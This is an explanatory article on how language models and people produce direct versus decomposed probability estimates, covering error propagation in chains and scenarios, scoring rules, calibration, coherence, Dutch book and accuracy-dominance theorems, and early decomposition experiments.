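# Direct and Decomposed Probability Estimates in Language Model Forecasting and Risk Judgement

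## What direct and decomposed estimates are

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate the probability of a future event in two ways. A *direct estimate*, which some researchers call holistic, is the model's answer when a user asks the whole question at once. A *decomposed estimate* is the result of splitting the question into parts, getting a probability for each, and combining them by a stated rule such as multiplication. A forecaster whose probabilities were all consistent with one another would get the same number both ways, but both language models and people often get two different numbers.

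Suppose a user asks a language model whether a bill will pass the legislature this year. This is the *headline question*, the one whose probability the user wants. Asked directly, the model gives a 30% chance. Asked in parts, the same model gives a 60% chance that the bill leaves committee, a 70% chance that it passes if it does leave, and a 0% chance that it passes otherwise. These combine to 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.42, or 42%. The model has given two probabilities for the same event without receiving any news in between.

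The gap is 12 percentage points, but percentage points are a poor ruler for probabilities. A move from 1% to 2% doubles the risk; a move from 50% to 51% hardly matters. Researchers therefore often measure in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale 50% sits at 0, 1% at −4.60 and 2% at −3.89, so the step from 1% to 2% is about as long as the step from 33% to 50%. The direct estimate of 30% comes to −0.85 and the decomposed estimate of 42% to −0.32. The *residual* is the direct estimate minus the decomposed one in log-odds, here about −0.52, and the minus sign means that the direct answer is the lower of the two. (At exactly 0% or 100% the log-odds are infinite, so anyone who uses the scale has to cap extreme answers somewhere.)

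At least one of the three figures must change, but the laws of probability don't determine which. The user could raise the headline figure to 42%, or keep it at 30% and cut the chance of passing after committee from 70% to 50%, since 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. Cutting the committee figure to about 43% would also work, as would changing all three figures a little. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) works through a case with the same structure. A person puts the chance of dying from cancer at 35%, the chance of getting cancer at 40%, and the chance of dying from it once acquired at 70%. The product of the last two is 28%. If all three judgements have errors of the same size, and the errors are unrelated, a weighted average of 35% and 28% gives 31%. The same formula gives the bill about a 36% chance of passing. The other two estimates must then fall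 to match, for example to 55% for getting through committee and 66% for passing after that.

That compromise depends on the assumption of equal errors. A user who took the committee figure from long records and the rest from a hunch should reach a different compromise. Lindley and colleagues quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who complained in 1954 that people can use the theory of personal probability to detect an inconsistency in their opinions, but not to decide which opinion to change.

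### Four ways to split a question

*Fermi estimation*, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, expresses an unknown quantity as a product of quantities that are easier to guess. Someone who wanted a base rate for the bill might estimate how many bills an imaginary legislature passes in a year by multiplying 400 members by 20 bills each and a 3% success rate, which gives 240. If one factor is ten times too high, so is the answer, unless an error in the other direction cancels it. Because these errors multiply, it is natural to count them in orders of magnitude (powers of ten).

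Errors can be large. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 freely downloadable models 529 Fermi questions. Depending on the model, a single answer was within roughly a factor of three of the truth on 12–34% of the questions and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30–63%. These were small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

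The bill itself is a *chain of conditional steps*. Each step has to happen for the next to be possible, and the rule is

P(passes) = P(leaves committee) × P(passes | leaves committee),

where the upright bar means "given that". A longer chain might add a second chamber and a signature, with one more factor for each. The words after the bar matter a good deal. Suppose a model ignores them and, asked for the chance of passing given that the bill leaves committee, returns its overall chance of passing, 42%. Multiplying that by 60% gives 25%, which counts the committee hurdle twice.

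Not every question has hurdles in a row. Often an event could happen under several circumstances, and more easily under some than others. The forecaster then lists *scenarios* that exclude one another and together cover every possibility, and takes a weighted sum:

P(A) = P(S₁) × P(A | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(A | S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(A | Sₙ).

This is the law of total probability. The bill's chain is a special case with two scenarios, in one of which passage is impossible. The same bill can also be split in other ways. Suppose the head of government has a 30% chance of endorsing it, and the bill has a 70% chance of passing with the endorsement and a 20% chance without. The sum is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.35, a third number for the same event. An event can therefore have many decomposed estimates, one for each way of splitting it. Lindley and colleagues make this point about an energy crisis,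 whose probability an analyst can build up from the chance of an oil embargo or, equally well, from the chance of a breakthrough in solar power.

The remaining form is a *list of separate routes*, any one of which would be enough. Suppose the bill's text could become law either by passing on its own (30%) or by being attached to a budget package (20%). If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that both fail, 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 44%. If they are mutually exclusive, it is the sum of the two probabilities, 50%. If the budget route could succeed only in a year when the bill would have passed anyway, it adds nothing and the total stays at 30%. The forecaster has to know how the routes are related to choose the right calculation, and any route left off the list is implicitly given a probability of zero.

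Builders of forecasting systems already include these forms in their prompts. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which models research past events using only the news available at the time. The prompt instructs models to use code for calculations such as chained conditionals, scenario mixtures and "at-least-one-of-k" probabilities. It also instructs them to skip the calculation if they would have to invent the inputs, because the result would still be a guess.

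### Three practices that share a name

People use "decomposition" for at least three different things, and evidence about one of them may not carry over to the others.

In a decomposed estimate in the strict sense, the model estimates each part in a separate call and a formula combines the results. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) does this with the law of total probability. If the unknown circumstance has K possible states, the model receives one question about the headline event, K questions about how likely each state is, and K about how likely the event is given each state. Each question starts a new conversation, so no answer can influence another. The model never sees the total, so it can't adjust a part to make the total look right. The 42% for the bill is a decomposed estimate in the full sense only when it is produced this way, and only then does the residual compare two separate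 judgements.

In a looser practice, a model receives *sub-forecasts*, which are forecasts on smaller questions, and then judges the whole question. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an agent write a few subquestions for each headline question. OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast them, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro received the results along with the original research. The researchers told Gemini to use the sub-forecasts if it found them helpful but to be careful not to anchor to them too much, and no rule tied its answer to them. A model in Gemini's place could read 60% and 70% for the bill's two steps and still answer 33%. That answer would be a direct estimate, made with more information. The Forecast-Dojo prompt similarly treats a computed result as one piece of evidence and still requires the model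 to commit to a number of its own.

A model can also reason step by step within a single answer, in text that researchers call a *chain of thought*. For their ordinary forecasts, Bosse and colleagues asked models to work through the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, the same question over longer and shorter periods, the case for no and the case for yes, and then give a percentage. A model that treats the bill this way may well write 60%, 70% and 42% before its final figure. But the whole question is in its context throughout, and it can choose parts that fit a number it was already likely to give, or calculate 42% and then report 35%. Separate experiments test *faithfulness*, which is whether the written steps produce the final number.

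Some systems fall between direct and decomposed estimates. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) object to what they call narrative aggregation, in which a model lists and weighs its evidence in prose, then attaches a probability that nobody can trace. Their system makes the model first derive a base probability, from a quantitative model where one fits, and then give each further consideration a multiplier for the odds. A formula combines these into a final probability. For example, a base probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a consideration that doubles the odds raises them to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. The combination is mechanical, but the parts all come from one agent that has seen the headline question, so they are not independent of its overall judgement.

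The word "direct" describes how the user asks, and a model asked directly may still split the question up in its reasoning before it replies. Potash asked seven models for only a probability, and they still averaged between about 400 and 16,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer. A direct estimate is also different from the probability that a model assigns to a sentence. Language models assign probabilities to strings of text, so one can read off how likely the words "the bill passes" are to come next. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) notes that this sentence probability shifts with paraphrase and falls as the sentence gets longer, whereas a direct question asks the model how likely the statement is to be true.

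### Scores, calibration and coherence

The usual way to grade a forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for "happened" and 0 for "did not". Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. If the bill has failed by the end of the year, the direct estimate scores 0.30² = 0.09 and the decomposed estimate scores 0.42² = 0.18, so the direct estimate does better. If the bill has passed, the scores are 0.49 and 0.34, and the decomposed estimate does better. One bill can't show which method is more accurate, so researchers average the score over hundreds of questions.

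The score suits the job because it is *proper*, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If the bill's chance really is 30%, a report of 30% has an expected score of 0.210 and a report of 42% has one of 0.224. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such scores to train a forecasting model as well as to grade it, which is possible because the score can be calculated from the stated probability and the outcome, without knowing the true chance. Published scores are not always comparable, because benchmarks with many-option questions add up the squared errors over all the options. On such questions in AlphaBet's tests, spreading the probability evenly scores 0.771, which would be a very poor result on the yes-or-no scale.

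*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Lindley and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster who gives a two-thirds chance of rain on many days. If rain falls on about two thirds of them, the forecaster is calibrated. If it falls on half, the forecasts may still be useful to a listener who remembers to read this forecaster's two thirds as one half. Calibration describes a set of forecasts, so a single forecast, such as the 30% for the bill, is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated. A forecaster can also be calibrated without being able to tell likelier events from less likely ones. About 29% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated came out yes, so someone who answered 29% to every question would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro got a better score, 0.134, by telling likelier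 events from less likely ones.

A set of probabilities has *coherence*, or consistency in everyday language, if it obeys the laws of probability. A weather forecaster who gives 40% for rain on Monday, 80% for rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday, and 20% for rain on both days is incoherent, because the first two figures imply 32% for both days. The model with the bill made the same kind of mistake, which can be found before the outcome is known. An incoherent forecaster who bets can lose money to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets at the forecaster's own probabilities that makes a profit for the other side whatever happens.

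But coherence measures only whether a forecaster's numbers agree with each other, not whether they are accurate. Suppose another model gives the bill a 90% chance of leaving committee, a 90% chance of passing if it does, and, when asked directly, an 81% chance of passing. Its residual is zero. Suppose also that bills of this kind pass about one time in thirty, and that this one fails. The coherent model then scores 0.66, several times worse than either of the incoherent model's two answers. A user who saw the incoherent model's 30% and 42% could at least infer that one of them was wrong, but the coherent model's answers would give no sign that 81% was far too high.

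## What theory predicts about their errors and about consistency

When a direct and a decomposed estimate disagree, which one to trust depends on how large the errors in each tend to be and on whether the errors in the parts tend to go in the same direction. Short algebra shows when splitting a question should help and how to combine the two estimates. A separate theory shows that inconsistent forecasts carry a guaranteed loss, but this result is less useful to someone with a single question than they might hope.

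### When splitting a question reduces error

Consider a chain of four conditional steps whose probabilities multiply to give the headline probability. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so on a logarithmic scale the error in the answer is the sum of the errors in the four factors. It is convenient to count in powers of ten, or log10 units. An error of 0.3 is then a factor of 2, and an error of 0.8 is a factor of about 6. (For probabilities of a few per cent or less, one such unit is about 2.3 units of log-odds. For larger probabilities the sums below are only rough, because no probability can exceed 1.)

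Suppose a forecaster's direct estimates have errors with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.8 on a base-10 log scale. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 6 of the truth. Suppose each of the four factors is easier to judge, with an SD of 0.3. If their errors are independent, the variances (the squares of the SDs) add up. Four times 0.3² is 0.36, so the product has an SD of 0.6, or a factor of 4, and the decomposed estimate is usually more accurate. The product's SD is 0.6 rather than 1.2, the sum of the four SDs, because an overestimate of one factor often cancels part of an underestimate of another.

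The cancelling depends on independence. If the errors in any two factors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the product of n factors, each with SD s, is

n × s² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

With four factors, the variance of the decomposed estimate is 0.36 × (1 + 3ρ). The direct estimate has a variance of 0.64, so the two methods have equal variance when 1 + 3ρ = 0.64/0.36, which means a correlation ρ of about 0.26.

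| Correlation between the factors' errors | SD of the decomposed estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | factor of 4 |
| 0.26 | 0.80 (same as the direct estimate) | factor of 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | factor of 9 |
| 1 | 1.20 | factor of 16 |

Errors can easily reach a correlation of 0.26, because one forecaster usually supplies all the factors. A forecaster who overrates a government's competence will probably overrate its bill's chances in committee, on the floor and at the signing. Asking a language model about each step in a separate conversation doesn't remove a misconception that affects all its answers. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* identifies multiplication as especially sensitive to correlated errors, and notes that forecasters mostly use decomposition for highly uncertain quantities. The formula supports that practice, since decomposition can more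 easily improve on a direct estimate with a very large error.

Adding steps can make the estimate worse. Suppose the forecaster splits each of the four factors in two. If the eight new parts are no easier to judge than the four old ones, the SD rises to 0.3 × √8 = 0.85, and the decomposed estimate is less accurate than the direct one even with independent errors. The eight-part version improves on the four-part one only if each new part has an SD below about 0.21. Splitting may also reduce accuracy when the partial judgements are more complex or less familiar than the overall one, or when the number of judgements tires the forecaster out. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes this point from a 2006 review of judgemental forecasting, which credits it to Goodwin and Wright.

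The calculation above includes random errors, which are too high about as often as too low, but not bias, which is error consistently in one direction. The most common bias probably comes from omitting a route. A chain describes one way for the event to happen, so its product is too low if there are others. In the worked case, with independent errors, the decomposed estimate has a mean squared error of 0.36 plus the square of its bias, compared with 0.64 for an unbiased direct estimate. The two are equal when the bias reaches √(0.64 − 0.36) = 0.53, a factor of 3.4. So splitting has no advantage if the chain covers a route with less than about 30% of the event's total probability.

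Misjudged conditional probabilities can do as much damage. Suppose each of four steps, considered by itself, has a 50% chance, but success at one step makes success at the next much likelier, so that each of the last three has an 80% chance given the steps before it. The right product is 0.5 × 0.8³ = 26%. A forecaster who gives 50% at every step, ignoring what the earlier successes imply, gets 6%. The forum post cites several writers, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky and Gwern Branwen, who argue that multiplying steps reliably underestimates probabilities. "Reliably" seems too strong as a matter of algebra. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of four steps that deserve 80% gets 66% where the right answer is 41%. But omitted routes can only push the product down, and so can ignoring the support that one success gives the next, which makes underestimates the more natural worry. (Analysts of large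 risks sometimes also set probability aside for a flaw in the argument itself.)

### Why scenarios behave differently from chains

A weighted sum over scenarios is more forgiving. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out its random error from the errors in its components. As Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, summarises their model, each stated probability is a true score plus a random error, and the forecaster combines the stated probabilities by the law of total probability. Write pᵢ for the probability of scenario i and qᵢ for the probability of the event in that scenario. If errors in the p's are unrelated to errors in the q's, the variance of the total is the sum, over all pairs of scenarios i and j, of

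pᵢpⱼ × cov(error in qᵢ, error in qⱼ) + qᵢqⱼ × cov(error in pᵢ, error in pⱼ) + the product of the two covariances.

A covariance is the correlation between two errors times both their SDs, and an error's covariance with itself is its variance.

The earlier split of the bill by endorsement gave 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 35%. If each of the three judgements has an SD of 10 percentage points, errors in the two conditional probabilities contribute (0.3² + 0.7²) × 0.1² = 0.0058 to the variance. An error in the chance of endorsement shifts weight between the scenarios, so its effect is proportional to the difference between 70% and 20%, and it contributes 0.5² × 0.1² = 0.0025. The interaction between the errors adds 0.0002. The total variance is 0.0085, an SD of 9.2 points. This is slightly better than a direct estimate with an SD of 10 points, but the gain hardly justifies two additional questions.

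If the errors in the two conditional probabilities are perfectly correlated, as they might be if the forecaster overrates this legislature, the SD rises to 11.2 points. Splitting is then slightly less accurate than estimating directly, whereas perfect correlation doubled the error of the four-step chain. The effect is smaller here because the scenario weights sum to one, so the weighted sum averages the conditional errors, while a product accumulates the errors of all its factors.

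According to Cho, Ravinder and colleagues concluded that splitting an estimate into components can reduce error considerably, particularly when the forecaster can assess the components more precisely than the whole, but that adding components helps only up to a point. For example, with n equally likely scenarios and independent errors of the same size in the conditional probabilities, the variance from those errors shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so each added scenario reduces it by less. Going from one scenario to two halves this variance, and going from nine to ten reduces it by a tenth. Cho found the same pattern for weighted sums of ratings, which people use for decisions such as comparing job offers.

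*Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) objects to such models' assumption that the precision of each judgement and the informativeness of the split stay fixed as the number of scenarios grows. For some of these quantities that is mathematically impossible, and for the others it is unrealistic, since somebody who distinguishes twenty scenarios has less information about each. When the paper lets these quantities vary, splitting never helps in some cases, always helps in others, and in others helps only near a best number of scenarios. So the theory gives no general recommendation about how finely to split.

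For plain sums, Cho reports three conditions that the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong gave in 1985. Splitting should improve accuracy if the segments are relatively independent and of about equal importance, and the forecaster has good information about each. Equal importance matters because the segments' errors cancel less when one segment dominates. If a total consists of two equal halves, each with an independent error of 20%, the error in the total is 14%. If one segment makes up 90% of the total, the error is 18%, so splitting helps very little.

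### Weighting the two estimates

A user who has both estimates doesn't have to choose between them. Suppose both are unbiased and the errors in one are independent of the errors in the other. If the direct estimate gets a weight of w and the decomposed estimate gets the rest, the variance of the weighted average, on the log scale, is

w² × 0.64 + (1 − w)² × 0.36.

This is smallest when w = 0.36/(0.64 + 0.36) = 0.36. (The weight equals the decomposed estimate's variance only because the two variances sum to 1.) Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting, since each estimate's weight is proportional to one over its variance. The combination has a variance of 0.23 and an SD of 0.48, both lower than for either estimate alone. If the direct estimate is 1% and the decomposed estimate is 4%, the weighted average of their logarithms corresponds to 2.4%.

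Users rarely know the error sizes well enough to work out the best weights, but equal weights are only slightly worse, with an SD of 0.50 instead of 0.48. An estimate can also be useful even when it is less accurate than the other. With a correlation of 0.5 among its factors, the decomposed estimate has an SD of 0.95, compared with 0.8 for the direct estimate. But if the two estimates' errors are still independent of each other, combining them with the best weights gives an SD of 0.61.

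That last condition may not hold, because the same forecaster makes both estimates. In the original case, with SDs of 0.8 and 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates' errors lowers the best weight on the direct estimate to 0.23. The combined SD is then 0.58, hardly better than the 0.6 of the decomposed estimate alone. At a correlation of 0.75, which is the ratio of the smaller SD to the larger, the best weight on the direct estimate is zero, so it adds nothing to the decomposed one.

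The usual size of the gap between the two estimates helps show whether they share errors. With SDs of 0.8 and 0.6 and independent errors, the gap has an SD of 1.0, so a tenfold difference between the estimates would be ordinary. If they usually differ by much less, they probably share errors. For instance, a gap with an SD of 0.5 would imply a correlation of about 0.78 between the errors. So a forecaster whose two estimates nearly always agree may be making the same mistake twice, in which case averaging them would help very little.

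The same logic extends to the parts, which also have to change if the final set is to be consistent. Its general form comes from business forecasting, where a company may forecast total sales and also the sales of each region, and find that the regions don't add up to the total. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman solved this problem in 2019 for any number of levels, in *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Through Trace Minimization*. Put all the original forecasts in a list ŷ. Let S be the table of ones and zeros that records which bottom-level quantities add up to which totals, and let W hold the variances and covariances of the forecast errors. The reconciled forecasts are

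ỹ = S(S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹S′W⁻¹ŷ,

where S′ is S with its rows and columns swapped, and W⁻¹ is the inverse of W. In words, the formula finds the set of numbers that adds up exactly and requires the smallest total adjustment, where changing a precise forecast counts for more than changing a vague one. If the original forecasts are unbiased and W is right, no other unbiased linear adjustment has a smaller total error variance.

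A chain of four steps fits this form on the log scale, because the logarithm of the headline probability is the sum of the logarithms of the factors. With the numbers above and independent errors, adjusting the headline estimate closes 64% of the gap, and adjusting each factor closes 9%. When the direct estimate is 1% and the product is 4%, the headline estimate rises to 2.4% and each factor falls by about 12%. Inverse-variance weighting gave the same headline figure. With equal errors, the formula also reproduces the compromise of Lindley and colleagues over the cancer figures. A sum over scenarios needs an approximation first, because it multiplies one uncertain figure by another.

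If W is right, reconciliation makes no forecast worse on average, including the headline. The headline's SD drops from 0.8 to 0.48, and each factor's drops from 0.30 to 0.29. The qualifications "if W is right" and "on average" are serious, because a user needs many resolved questions to estimate W, and a biased part, such as a chain that omits a route, passes some of its bias on to the headline.

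### The Dutch book theorem

Older results about consistency hold in every case and can be applied without knowing how large the errors are. Bruno de Finetti proved the best known of them in 1937. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states it for finitely many events: a forecaster's probabilities rule out a Dutch book if and only if a single probability distribution fits all of them.

The bill example shows how a Dutch book works. Suppose the model traded at its original probabilities of 60% for the bill leaving committee, 70% for it passing if it does, and 30% for it passing overall. A bettor buys a ticket from the model for $0.30 that pays $1 if the bill passes. The bettor then sells the model two tickets. One costs $0.70 and also pays $1 if the bill passes, but its price is refunded if the bill never leaves committee. The other costs $0.42 and pays $0.70 if the bill leaves committee.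 Each price is fair by the model's own figures, and the bettor has taken in a net $0.82.

If the bill dies in committee, the bettor refunds $0.70 and keeps $0.12. If the bill leaves committee and then fails, the bettor pays $0.70 on the committee ticket and again keeps $0.12. If it passes, the $1 the bettor collects cancels the $1 the bettor owes, the bettor again pays $0.70 on the committee ticket, and the profit is still $0.12. This profit corresponds to the 12-point gap between the direct and decomposed estimates, and the bettor can collect it without knowing anything about politics.

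One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a single distribution fits all the stated probabilities, every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution. Any combination of the bets also averages zero, so it can't make money in every possible outcome. The other half has a geometric proof. A set of n forecasts can be represented as a point in n-dimensional space, and each possible outcome as a point whose coordinates are 1 for the events that happen and 0 for the rest. The coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these outcome points. An incoherent forecast lies outside the region they fill, so a single flat surface can separate it from all the outcome points, and the tilt of that surface gives the stakes for the Dutch book. For conditional probabilities, as in the bill's case, de Finetti used bets that lapse if the condition fails. *Dutch Books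 for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the size of the largest sure profit to score models.

The theorem's result about betting is undisputed, but its implications for belief are not. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the usual reasoning that degrees of belief make certain bets acceptable, and incoherent ones make acceptable a set of bets that loses for sure, so one ought to be coherent. Some versions add that the person will take the bets. But a language model that writes a risk estimate for a report takes no bets, and a person who sees the sure loss coming can decline the last one. Defenders can reply that the bets only illustrate an existing fault, which is that the forecaster values the same thing at two different prices. Someone who doubts that this is a fault when no money changes hands will want an argument about accuracy.

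### What accuracy dominance guarantees

One set of forecasts *dominates* another if its total penalty, the sum of its scores over a fixed set of events, is lower however the events turn out. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) show that every incoherent set of forecasts is dominated by a coherent set, and that no coherent set is dominated by any other. De Finetti had proved this for squared error. They extended it to every continuous proper score, including the logarithmic score, under which a confident mistake can receive an infinite penalty.

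Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event A and 60% to its opposite, not-A. One of the two will happen, so the summed squared error will be 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 in either case. Moving both figures to 50% changes the total to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, so the error is certain to fall by 0.02 even though the forecaster has learned nothing about A.

The proof uses the same picture as the Dutch book. The two outcome points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts are the points on the line between them. The nearest of these to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the step from one to the other meets the line at a right angle. Pythagoras's theorem then gives, for either outcome,

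0.52 = 0.50 + 0.02,

where 0.02 is the squared length of the step. With more events, the step to the nearest coherent point makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction of every outcome point, so the gain is at least the squared length of the step. For other proper scores, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a more general measure that has the property the proof needs. Improper scores offer no such guarantee. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, forecasts of 60% and 60% would have a total error of 1.0 whatever happened, and so would forecasts of 50% and 50%.

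The guarantee applies to the total error across the set, so the error on the headline question can still rise. If A turns out true, the squared error on not-A falls from 0.36 to 0.25, but the error on A rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

| | Error on A | Error on not-A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, forecasts 60% and 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| A true, forecasts 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A false, forecasts 60% and 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
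| A false, forecasts 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

No repair can guarantee a better answer for a user who wanted only the probability of A and asked about not-A just to check it. Any single number between 0 and 1 is coherent by itself, and the other half of the theorem shows that no forecast dominates a coherent one. So 30% and 42% are both undominated answers to whether the bill will pass, even though they are incoherent together.

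Giving the headline question more weight in the total reduces this problem but does not remove it. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) allows measures of error that weight some propositions more than others, on the ground that some are more important to know. If errors on A count nine times as much as errors on not-A, the nearest coherent pair is 58% and 42%, and the weighted total error falls by 0.036 whether A is true or false. But if A is true, the error on A still rises from 0.160 to 0.176. As the weight on A grows, the recommended change to A shrinks towards zero, so it can neither worsen nor improve the headline estimate by much.

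A dominating repair is not always the best one. The forecaster could leave A at 60% and cut not-A to 40%. That pair is coherent but doesn't dominate the original, because its total penalty is 0.32 if A is true and 0.72 if A is false. Only coherent pairs with A between about 49% and 51% dominate. But if the 60% for A came from good records and A really has a 60% chance, the expected penalty for 60% and 40% is 0.48, below the guaranteed 0.50 for 50% and 50%. A user who has evidence about which figure is more reliable should use it, as inverse-variance weighting does, and give up the guarantee of improving on the original.

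### Whether near-consistency is worth anything

Few forecasters can be perfectly coherent about many questions at once. The theorems so far show that every incoherent set of probabilities is flawed, but they don't distinguish large violations from small ones, such as giving two mutually exclusive outcomes 60% each rather than 51% each. On their own, they therefore give no reason to make forecasts less incoherent unless the forecasts become fully coherent.

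In 2017, the philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel measured the incoherence of a set of estimates by its distance to the nearest coherent set, using a distance that matches the scoring rule. They proved, for a wide class of scores that includes squared error, that moving any part of the way straight towards that coherent set reduces both the incoherence and the total penalty, whatever happens. If a forecaster moves from 60% and 60% to 55% and 55%, the guaranteed total penalty falls from 0.52 to 0.505, and the sure loss on a pair of $1 bets falls from $0.20 to $0.10. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel argues on such grounds that being less incoherent is better both for representing the world and for guiding action. Konek summarises this argument in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* and contends that it needs a small change.

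The theorem applies only to movement along one path. It doesn't imply that the more coherent of any two sets of forecasts will have the lower penalty. Somebody who gives 90% to A and 15% to not-A is much closer to coherence than somebody who gives 60% to both. But if A is false, the first forecaster's total penalty is 1.53, about three times the second's 0.52. The theorem therefore doesn't justify comparing two models by their consistency alone.

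The guaranteed gain also shrinks quickly as the inconsistency gets smaller. For an event and its opposite, the gain is half the square of the difference between the sum of the two probabilities and 1. Forecasts of 60% and 60% sum to 1.2, so correcting them gains at least 0.02, while forecasts of 51% and 51% sum to 1.02, so the guaranteed gain is only 0.0002. For guaranteed accuracy, then, most of the benefit comes from removing large inconsistencies, and much effort to remove small ones would be hard to justify.

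*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2022) raises a different difficulty. Updating by Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise a probability on new evidence, can leave an incoherent forecaster less coherent than before. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance that a machine is faulty and a 99% chance that it is not. The forecaster expects the alarm to sound 90% of the time with a fault and 4% of the time without one, and puts the overall chance of an alarm at 5%. These mistakes are small, since the first two figures add up to 101% and the overall chance of an alarm should be 5.8%. If the alarm then sounds, Bayes's rule gives 0.02 × 0.90/0.05 = 36% for a fault and 0.99 × 0.04/0.05 = 79% for no fault, which add up to 115%. Dividing by a small probability has magnified a small mistake. If a forecaster can lose near-coherence this easily, having it may be partly a matter of luck.

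One reply is that the problem lies in the updating rule. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that the standard rule is not defined for incoherent starting probabilities. They adapt an argument about betting over time to find a property that good updating plans should have whether or not the forecaster starts out coherent. In the alarm case, the forecaster can also fix the problem by scaling 2% and 99% to sum to 100% before the alarm, then calculating the chance of an alarm from the other figures. The updated probabilities are then 31% for a fault and 69% for no fault. This suggests that making probabilities consistent helps more before further calculations than after them, at least when those calculations divide by small numbers.

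A more basic objection is that coherence demands too much, because it requires full confidence in every logical truth, including those nobody has worked out. Savage himself raised this problem for the theory of personal probability in 1967. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must calculate it to comply with the theory, even when the calculation costs more than the prize. That same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, Ian Hacking proposed counting as possible whatever a person doesn't yet know to be false, so that someone who hasn't done the calculation can coherently spread probability over all ten digits.

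Hacking's proposal makes the standard attainable but lenient, because a forecaster who never checks whether the numbers fit together would never be at fault. A different defence keeps full coherence as an ideal that people can approach but not reach. In 1996, Lyle Zynda compared this ideal to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe produces a perfect cylinder, but the specification distinguishes better parts from worse ones and gives the manufacturer a reason to improve the lathe. The comparison works only if being closer to the ideal is better, as it is for a part that has to fit a hole. De Bona and Staffel's theorem establishes that forecasts improve as they move towards coherence along the direct path, but it does not cover other paths.

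The statistician I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which ignores the effort of thinking, from type II rationality, which takes it into account. He also allowed probabilities to change through thought alone, without new evidence, as when a chess player calculates a few more moves. By Good's standard, a forecaster who knowingly leaves an inconsistency in place may be fully rational if finding and removing it would take more effort than the correction is worth.

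Complete consistency can require a great deal of computation. Twenty yes-or-no questions with no known links between them allow 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of answers, and thirty allow about a billion. Andrews notes that the time a computer needs to find the best Dutch book grows manageably with the number of combinations and events, but the number of combinations can grow very quickly. Partial checks take much less work, since comparing an event with its opposite requires only one more question. Andrews also argues that the huge number of possible tests, an obstacle with human subjects, may be an advantage with language models, because researchers can generate questions and collect answers in large numbers with little effort. This weakens the limited-capacity objection in the case of machines, but a check should still be worth the effort it takes.

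Under Good's standard, the value of consistency also depends on the decision. Suppose a company will prepare for the bill if its chance of passing is above 10%. The company would prepare on either the direct estimate of 30% or the decomposed estimate of 42%, so reconciling them would not change its decision. If the threshold were 35%, the two estimates would lead to opposite decisions, and finding out which is wrong could be well worth the effort.

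## Experiments with people who broke estimates into parts

Only experiments can show how large people's errors are when they estimate the whole and when they estimate the parts. In the best-known experiments, people estimated quantities they didn't know, such as the number of car accidents in a year, rather than the probability of an event. Here a direct estimate is a guess at the whole quantity, and a decomposed estimate is the product of guesses at its factors. The researchers could look up the right answers and score every guess immediately.

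### Guessing large quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the Wharton business school up to five problems. About half the students in each class, chosen at random, answered directly, and the rest estimated the parts of each problem. For example, one problem asked how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The second group estimated the population, the size of a family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids, the packs used per owner and the share of film that was colour. The researchers split the problems without knowing the answers, and chose parts that people had fairly good general information about. They measured error as a ratio, so a score of 5 means an estimate five times too high or too low.

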